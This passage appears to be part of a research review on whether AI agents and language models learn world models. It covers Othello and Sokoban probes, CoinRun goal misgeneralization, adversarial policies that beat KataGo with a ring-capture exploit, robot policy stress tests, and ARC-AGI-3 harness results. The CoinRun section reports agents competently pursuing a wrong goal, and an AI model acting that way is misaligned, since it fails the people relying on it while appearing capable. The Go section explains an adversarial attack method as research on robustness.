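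Under distribution shift, it still matters whether these rules are always true or only usually true. A complete set of legal-move patterns works on any board, including one that no game can reach. A rule like the one for A4 depends on how often B4 and C4 belong to the opponent, so it could fail more often in an unusual style of play. The edits to unreachable boards can't detect this weakness because they insert the finished board directly, which tests only the step from the board to the legal moves. Unusual but legal games would test the step from the moves played to the board.

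### Random games and championship games

People cite Othello as evidence both for and against the claim that sequence models learn world models. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing models trained on different games. Nanda and colleagues edited only the model trained on synthetic games. That model also passed Vafa and colleagues' compression, distinction and detour tests almost perfectly, while the model trained on championship games failed them.

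The probes also recovered the board less accurately from the championship model. They got 9.4% of squares wrong, or about six out of 64, compared with about one for the synthetic model. Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model, but the internal and behavioural evidence still rank the two models in the same order.

It isn't clear which difference between the two datasets is responsible. Championship games cover fewer kinds of positions, and the championship model trained on only about 112,000 games, while the synthetic model trained on nearly 180 times as many. The championship model's task was also different, because predicting an expert's move requires more than knowing which moves are legal. Li and colleagues measured how much each square affected a prediction. In the synthetic model, almost all of the influence came from the squares that made the move legal, but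 many other squares also affected the championship model's predictions.

The championship data can't easily explain a later result from Vafa and colleagues. Their Othello transformer predicted legal moves well but didn't consistently use the board when it learned a new task. Nanda and colleagues probed a different network, so this result doesn't strictly conflict with theirs. Both results could hold for a single network if it used its representation of the board to predict moves but not to learn a new task.

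### Plans in an agent without an explicit model

Othello-GPT predicts moves but doesn't try to win. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that pursues a goal. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning and has no component built to predict the next state. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, and the network updates them three times before every move.

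Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. Each probe had just 160 parameters and received only the part of the memory that corresponds to the square. The probes predicted much better than similar probes that received the board itself.

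Together, the probes' predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes develop before the agent moved, growing forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once. In one level, the planned route for a box first ran through a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and its target. After a few more updates, the route changed to a longer one that avoided the corridor. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, giving it 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

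For the edits, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

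| Route and type of edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The untrained vectors' success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Apparently, disturbing the memory along the short route was sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained vectors did much better in most cases, but their advantage was modest for box routes in the first layer.

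This is strong evidence that the agent plans, but less direct evidence that it has a next-state predictor. The probes decode what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result, but not what would happen after an arbitrary action. To avoid blocking a corridor, the agent must have some information about the effects of its moves, but the experiment doesn't extract that information separately.

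Bush and colleagues also read the agent's plans in altered levels. With five or six boxes instead of four, the plans still connected boxes to targets. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. Plans formed even in levels where the agent itself wasn't on the board, although some later disappeared for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The researchers present these cases as examples and don't give success rates. The rules for pushing boxes stayed the same in all these levels, so an agent with a correct implicit model wouldn't have had to change it.

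### Does the edit assume what it should prove?

Richens and colleagues object that editing "risks circular reasoning". An edit counts as evidence for a world model only if the agent's behaviour then changes as it should. But Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that an agent behaves well under interventions, and such behaviour already implies that the agent has a causal model. Requiring it may therefore amount to assuming the model.

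The best reply is that researchers measure whether the behaviour changes correctly after an edit, and it might not. If Othello-GPT had stored a board but never used it, the edited network would still have made about 2.7 errors per position. The theorems support the case for editing because they explain why consistent success under interventions is evidence of a causal model.

The objection does apply if researchers search for any change that produces the desired output and then call what they changed "the board". They could probably make many networks output the legal moves of a different position that way. The Othello experiments avoid this because the probes learned from the true board, without using the network's predictions. Li and colleagues did choose the starting layer that gave the best results, but that one choice can't explain correct results on 1,000 different boards.

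The Sokoban probes are more open to doubt because they learned from the agent's own later moves. A vector that predicts "step left here" might simply be a command to step left. But the researchers gave a direction only at the start of the long route, and a command for one step wouldn't explain the rest, since the agent had to find the remaining way and finish the puzzle itself.

Part of the objection still stands. The theorems require good behaviour under every intervention in a large set, while the Othello edits changed one square at a time. The edits also changed the network rather than the game, so they show that the output follows the internal board, but not that the internal board would still be correct if the game changed.

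### Reading a network after the input has changed

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a small new world in the prompt. They assigned common, unrelated words to the positions of a grid or a line, so "city" might be next to "wing". The prompt listed the words met on a random walk through the grid, or pairs of neighbouring words from the line. The words' usual meanings don't reveal the layout, so the model has to work it out from the prompt.

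In the four open models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 13B, the activations for neighbouring words generally became more similar as the list grew longer, and distances between activations came to match distances in the grid. The researchers then tested whether the models could use this layout.

In the simplest test, a model had to name a word that could come next. It usually succeeded when it continued the list directly, but struggled when the list was in the user's message and the model had to answer in a separate reply. The layout in the activations was equally good in both cases.

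A harder test followed the list of words from the walk with examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two squares down", and asked about a new word. The best scores were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates instead of a walk, so the errors can't all come from failing to understand the rule. The activations also represented the layout less accurately during the examples than during the walk. The models had encoded the layout but mostly didn't carry it over to the new task.

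Lepori and colleagues call such a representation "inert". It is a clear case of a map that a probe would find but the model hardly uses. They read the activations but didn't edit them, so they can't show exactly where the information stopped having an effect.

The study also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of these did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

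Shift can also affect the probe. Richens and colleagues warn that a probe fitted in one environment may need retraining in another, so a bad reading could mean that the probe, rather than the network, has failed. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested this with language models that sometimes mix up which obligation in a text belongs to which entity. A probe trained once detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, and it kept this advantage in all six models under new vocabulary, new filler text or a new amount of interfering material. The average advantage under these shifts was 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). When two changes occurred together, the advantage disappeared in one of the six models. The researchers also used a probe to edit the activations whenever its reading disagreed with the model's answer, which raised accuracy in all eight models tested.

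## Game-playing agents and robots in altered environments

Researchers can also change the game instead of editing the network's activations. They train an agent until it plays well, alter one feature of its environment, check that the task is still possible, and measure how far the score falls.

To interpret an agent's score in the altered environment, we also need its score before the change, which shows whether it could do the task well, and the score of a policy that ignores the altered feature, which shows how often an agent would succeed by luck.

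### Breakout with a raised paddle

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) tested two kinds of agent on altered versions of Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. The first, A3C, trains a policy by reinforcement learning without building a next-state predictor. The second, a Schema Network, learns an explicit world model made of small rules. Each rule predicts one attribute of an object from the attributes of that object and its neighbours a moment earlier, and sometimes also from the agent's action. The agent then plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

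Neither agent trained on the altered versions. The table shows average scores:

| Version of the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target reappears elsewhere after each hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

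Objects move the same way in every version. The Schema Network's rules refer to neighbouring objects rather than fixed places on the screen, so they still apply when the paddle is higher.

A3C did much worse, but we don't have its score on standard Breakout, so we can't tell how much its performance fell or whether it was already weak. The Schema Network's designers also gave it objects that were already separated and labelled, and had it look for causes among each object's neighbours. One version of A3C received similar labels, but not the built-in focus on neighbours. We therefore can't separate the benefit of having an explicit model from the benefit of the structure the designers supplied.

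Another test gives a fairer comparison, because the Schema Network and A3C had both trained until their scores stopped improving. Bricks of some colours earned a point and others lost one. The colours were mixed at random in training, but in the test all the bricks that earned points were on one side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, compared with 1.6 for A3C with labels and −3.8 without. Scores varied a lot between games, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points.

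### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

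Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The two failures have different implications for the agent's model. The CoinRun agent could still jump over obstacles, so what it had learned about movement still worked after the change. Its mistake was about what caused the reward. Reaching the end of the level had coincided with reward only because the coin was there, and moving the coin was an intervention that separated the two. A next-state predictor need not include rewards, so an agent could predict every movement in CoinRun correctly and still run past the coin. Falling into pits would have been more direct evidence of a fault in the agent's model of movement, although bad planning could also explain it.

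In another of their games, the agent made both kinds of error. It earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent pursued a wrong goal by going out of its way to collect every key, although it needed only half of them. It also made a mistake about how the game works, sometimes spending the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of those it had already collected.

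It can also be unclear which goal counts as wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

A success rate alone can hide goal misgeneralization. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, mostly because the coin happened to be on its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

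Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent was pursuing instead. Their agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and showing a coin did not clearly change them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there. Training had left the actor and critic with different surface regularities, "move right" for the actor and "be at the wall" for the critic.

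### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, while the search tries sequences of moves under the rules of Go. KataGo therefore has a correct explicit model of how each move changes the board, but it can still misjudge which positions are good.

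In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position, but could only make legal moves. The rules stayed the same, but the kinds of position KataGo had to play changed. The most successful adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

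This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

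These win rates come from games against an opponent looking for a weakness, so they don't measure how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary games. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

### What went wrong with the rings

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can circulate, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and evaluates the ring as safe.

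Wu tested part of this idea by editing positions. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show how the network counts.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a Go program based on a transformer, which might have avoided the problem because it can pass information directly between distant points. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained further against it, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does and may never explore such positions.

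KataGo's developers had already tried to fix this weakness. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the new networks. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network running a larger search.

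Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions and tried a more thorough repair, with nine rounds in which the adversary and KataGo took turns to train against each other. These are the results for newly trained adversaries, with the unrepaired program for comparison:

| Go program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without repairs | 1,000,000 | 82% |
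| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. Another adversary, trained without access to the earlier rounds, beat the nine-round version of KataGo in 81% of games when it examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

### A missing concept or a gap in training?

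A deeper search makes KataGo harder to beat because the search applies the rules correctly and can eventually find the capture. But KataGo still usually lost when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. An amateur can see the danger by counting liberties. The main fault therefore seems to be in how the network evaluates positions, and search needs a lot of computation to compensate for it.

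KataGo may have this fault because large rings were rare in its training. But if missing examples were the only problem, learning about some rings should protect it against others. The new adversaries used rings of different sizes, in different places, and with different stones inside. The repaired networks handled some of these rings better than others, although people find them all about equally easy to handle.

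The networks thus seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring rather than a general way to judge whether a ring is safe. In that sense they lacked a concept, probably because of a gap in their training. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might teach it to them, but in their experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

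KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. A different adversary tricked it into giving away two stones that it could recapture only by breaking the rule against repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids, so lack of exposure to the rule doesn't explain the mistake.

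### Robots with a moved camera

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters these tasks in seven ways. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants, and policies train only on the unaltered tasks under the official procedure.

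*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports these success rates for its own policy:

| What changes | Number of variants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1,142 | 98.3% |
| Background | 1,076 | 93.3% |
| Image quality | 1,601 | 84.0% |
| Object positions or extra objects | 1,525 | 82.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 80.1% |
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 1,599 | 69.7% |
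| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 66.0% |

A policy can score fairly well overall and still fail most of the time under one kind of change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that came fourth out of 14 on LIBERO-Plus, with a total score of about 70%. The best policy, π0.5, scored 84.6%. Changes to lighting, background and image quality each lowered the fourth-placed policy's success rate by less than 2 percentage points, but when the camera moved, the rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8%.

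Moving the camera changes only the image, so a policy that fails may be unable to work out where objects are, or may have linked positions in the image directly to arm movements. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* describes a related difficulty. Many policies describe movements in fixed room coordinates, so the same intention can require very different outputs when the geometry changes. The paper's policy instead describes movements relative to a coordinate frame it selects from its observations, which helped most when the camera or starting pose changed.

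Moving an object is a better test of causal structure because the object's position determines where the arm has to go. The policy that failed with a moved camera also had trouble when objects were moved, which its designers attribute to its limited ability to adapt the arm's path to unfamiliar positions.

### Changing the robot's instructions

LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions without changing the task. If a scene appeared with only one task in training, a policy could succeed without using the instructions. A high score on reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands them.

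A newer test, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), applies each change at three levels of severity. These are some of its results for GR00T-N1.7, a robot policy adapted to LIBERO:

| What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Errors in the gripper's reported pose | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 61.5% | 62% | 61% |
| Distracting instruction | 63% | 64.5% | 61.5% |
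| Typing errors in the instruction | 61% | 56% | 42.5% |
| Distracting objects | 72% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference at any level, but more typing errors reduced the success rate by 18.5 points. This suggests the policy doesn't ignore the instruction completely, but it isn't good evidence of understanding, since unfamiliar spellings may just disturb the network. A more informative test would be to request a different object in the same scene. A robot that still reached for the old object would be making much the same mistake as the CoinRun agent.

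The scores with distracting objects rose as the supposed severity increased, so a "severe" change isn't always harder for the policy.

### Training on more varied levels

Training with more varied coin positions largely fixed the CoinRun failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins only in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Once the coin was sometimes away from the end, going to the coin scored better in training than moving right.

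The amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

The test of the CoinRun repair was also easier than the tests of the Go repairs, because the researchers placed the coins at random and nobody trained an adversary to find positions where the agent would still miss them.

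### When training without noise works better

Training in the test conditions isn't always best. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan et al., 2024) compared agents on 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Some agents trained in a noisy version of a game and others in the version without noise, and both groups then took the test in the noisy version.

The noise changed the transition probabilities. For a game with N states, the researchers drew a random number δ for each possible next state s′ and calculated:

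P_noisy(s′ | s, a) = (N × P(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′)) / (N + sum of all δ)

A ghost in Pac-Man could then occasionally jump to a place it couldn't normally reach. With δ = 0.5, a previously impossible transition gets a probability of about 0.5/N, so each new transition is rare when N, the number of states, is large.

In several cases, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy test than agents trained with it. The same happened with more meaningful changes. For example, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

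The effect depended on what the agents had explored during training. Agents trained on the test conditions tended to do better than agents trained without noise when the two groups had explored different combinations of states and actions. When the groups had explored mostly the same combinations, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. The paper also reports a positive correlation between the difference in exploration and the advantage of training without noise, although these results would suggest a negative correlation.

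The agents trained for only 1,000 games and learned a separate value for each combination of state and action. A likely explanation is that they learned these values faster without noise and the resulting policy still worked well when the game changed slightly. With unlimited experience, an agent that trained on the test conditions should eventually do at least as well as one that trained without noise.

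These agents had only a table of how good each action was, with no world model that could predict the next state. They could still do well after the transition probabilities changed, because the old actions remained good. A tester therefore has to check that a shift required a different policy before treating success under it as evidence of a world model.

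## Language-model agents in environments with unfamiliar rules

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew every level their agent had trained on. Hardly anyone knows a large language model's training data that well, and the data cover so much text and code that even a new puzzle may closely resemble thousands of examples in them.

In the reasoning tests that the ARC Prize Foundation ran before ARC-AGI-3, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 these grids as numbers, without naming the test or explaining the numbers, the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the puzzles use. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. Keeping the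 official puzzles secret doesn't prevent a model from training on similar ones, because a developer can have a model generate, solve and learn from millions of them.

Testers mainly get around this by changing a rule familiar to the model or by building a new environment.

### Changing a familiar rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues took the first approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They chose tasks that the language models of the time did well, then changed one convention in each. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. In other tasks, they numbered the items in a Python list from 1 instead of 0, or swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance on these counterfactual tasks, but clearly worse than under the usual conventions.

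A model that has learned how addition works in general only needs to know the new base. The drop therefore suggests that the models relied partly on patterns specific to base 10. But a model could also know the right procedure and make more mistakes in a base it has rarely practised, as most people would. The researchers used simple questions to check that the models understood the changed rule. This makes misunderstanding a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out lack of practice.

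These models are long out of date, and newer ones may have trained on the published tasks. The prompts also stated the new rule, so the models had to apply it but didn't have to discover it.

A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in games whose rules the model had to discover. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle built around common game mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It can't have learned them by playing, so it must have got them from its training or the opening screen. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Two games are weak evidence, but they show why testers should look at what an agent does before it can learn from playing.

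Familiar software can also have unfamiliar rules. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks based on the actions available on an iPhone, with another language model simulating the phone. Each task had hidden rules that the agent could discover by looking around. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents should first check which files have backups. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks.

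That figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. A failure could also mean that the agent understood how the phone worked but misjudged what the owner wanted.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 takes the second approach. The foundation set up a small game studio and built 135 games, 25 of which are public. The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Language models are told that they are playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. They have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting.

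The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also required that a million steps of random play not complete any level after the introductory one.

Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs. For each level, the foundation takes the number of actions h used by a typical successful human tester and the number a used by the agent, and calculates:

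level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 therefore scores 1% for that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. An agent that completed only the first three levels of that game, with twice the human number of actions, would score 25% on each and 10% for the game.

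A low score can therefore mean that an agent failed to learn the rules or that it learned them slowly. The foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a human, so an agent that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

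### Scores from March to September 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That score was measured against the second-best of ten human testers. The foundation later switched to the upper median, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In games with five levels, a model would get that score by completing the first level as efficiently as a person in about one game out of 13 and completing no other levels.

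Scores then rose quickly. The table's figures between March and July come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last one comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All are official scores on private games.

| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Alberto |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Alberto |
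| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

Astra scored 99.9% in a second setup, which used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. EconoTimes still reported the same two figures on 28 October 2026.

It isn't clear how much of this rise comes from a better ability to learn new rules. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. But The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the private games. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on genre-specific data, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

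Astra is newer still, so the same doubt applies. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It may learn rules from less evidence than people do, or it may have started with better guesses about how such games work, and action counts can't distinguish the two. But the private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so memorising the public games couldn't have produced this result.

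### What the agent carries from one move to the next

The software that connects a model to a game is called a harness. It sends the model each new screen, carries out the model's moves and determines which earlier information the model can still see on its next turn.

ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps the notes a model writes in its visible replies but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that this made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game afresh on every turn. The harness also drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning and replaced old history with a summary (compaction). On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

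OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect when it tested Astra itself. Its Provider Adapter harness applies the same two changes. These are the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
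| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. But the title overstates the harness's role. The adapter manages memory and, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no strategies for the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules by playing.

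With one harness built for particular games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, compared with 0% without the harness, but on another game it scored 0% with or without it. The harness's designers had in effect supplied part of the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize cofounder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. Because outside developers cannot access the private games, the claimed score probably refers to the easier public ones.

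Astra performs much worse in the ARC Prize harness that discards its reasoning from earlier moves than in the one that keeps it, although the network's weights are the same in both. If the weights already contained the rules of a game, losing that reasoning should make little difference. The large drop suggests that Astra's knowledge of a particular game is mostly in the material it carries from move to move. The network supplies more general knowledge, for example that objects persist and that pressing keys often moves things.

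In the Standard scores, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort thinks in private and the harness discards the result. ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation.

We also can't tell which part of the lost material mattered. It could have been the rules, an unfinished plan, or a record of what the agent had already tried. With reasoning set to none, the agent should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction or the fuller history may therefore account for much of the gain, but ARC Prize reports only the combined effect.

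### Is a page of notes an explicit world model?

Astra's notes in the Standard harness were short and precise. They recorded where objects were, what the controls did, and which moves to make next. For example, one note in an eighth level listed the lengths of several mechanisms and a plan to extend one, retract another, and then shorten the first again.

Such notes fall between an implicit and an explicit world model. Anyone can read them because they are stored outside the network, but the network has to interpret them to make a prediction. The private reasoning that the adapter preserves is harder to inspect, because even ARC Prize can't see it.

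In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs, and it used them to build fully explicit models. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Anyone could run these programs on a position that had never occurred. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

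Upreti and colleagues count a record as part of an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions. But an agent may not use a record even when it could, just as the language models that learned a grid of words mostly failed to apply it. Researchers could test this directly by changing one rule in the agent's notes and seeing whether its next moves follow the altered rule, much as others edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. The comparison of harnesses is a cruder test because it removes a lot of memory at once.

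### Exploring first and answering questions later

An agent can win a game without learning most of its rules. If pushing a blue block always opens a door, the agent doesn't need to find out what the red blocks do. A score for winning is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the agent's model.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen et al., 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure that separates learning from scoring. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward. It can restart the environment any number of times and decides when to stop. It is then scored in a changed version of the environment with a new goal, which it can reach only if it has learned the relevant part of how the original works.

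Because exploration earns no points, the agent can't simply learn which actions raise its score. The researchers tell it in advance what type of task to expect, but not the details.

Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this to 43 small grid worlds, including simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Each has three tasks:

- **Prediction:** the agent watches a sequence in which part of the grid is covered, then picks the correct content of the covered part from six options.
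- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to identify when. A late answer earns partial credit, and an answer before the change earns nothing.

A policy that can only reach one arrangement does not help an agent find the changed rule. This loosely resembles the theorem about agents that can pursue many goals, although the theorem requires far more than three tasks per environment.

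The results for six models were:

| Model | Prediction | Planning | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% |

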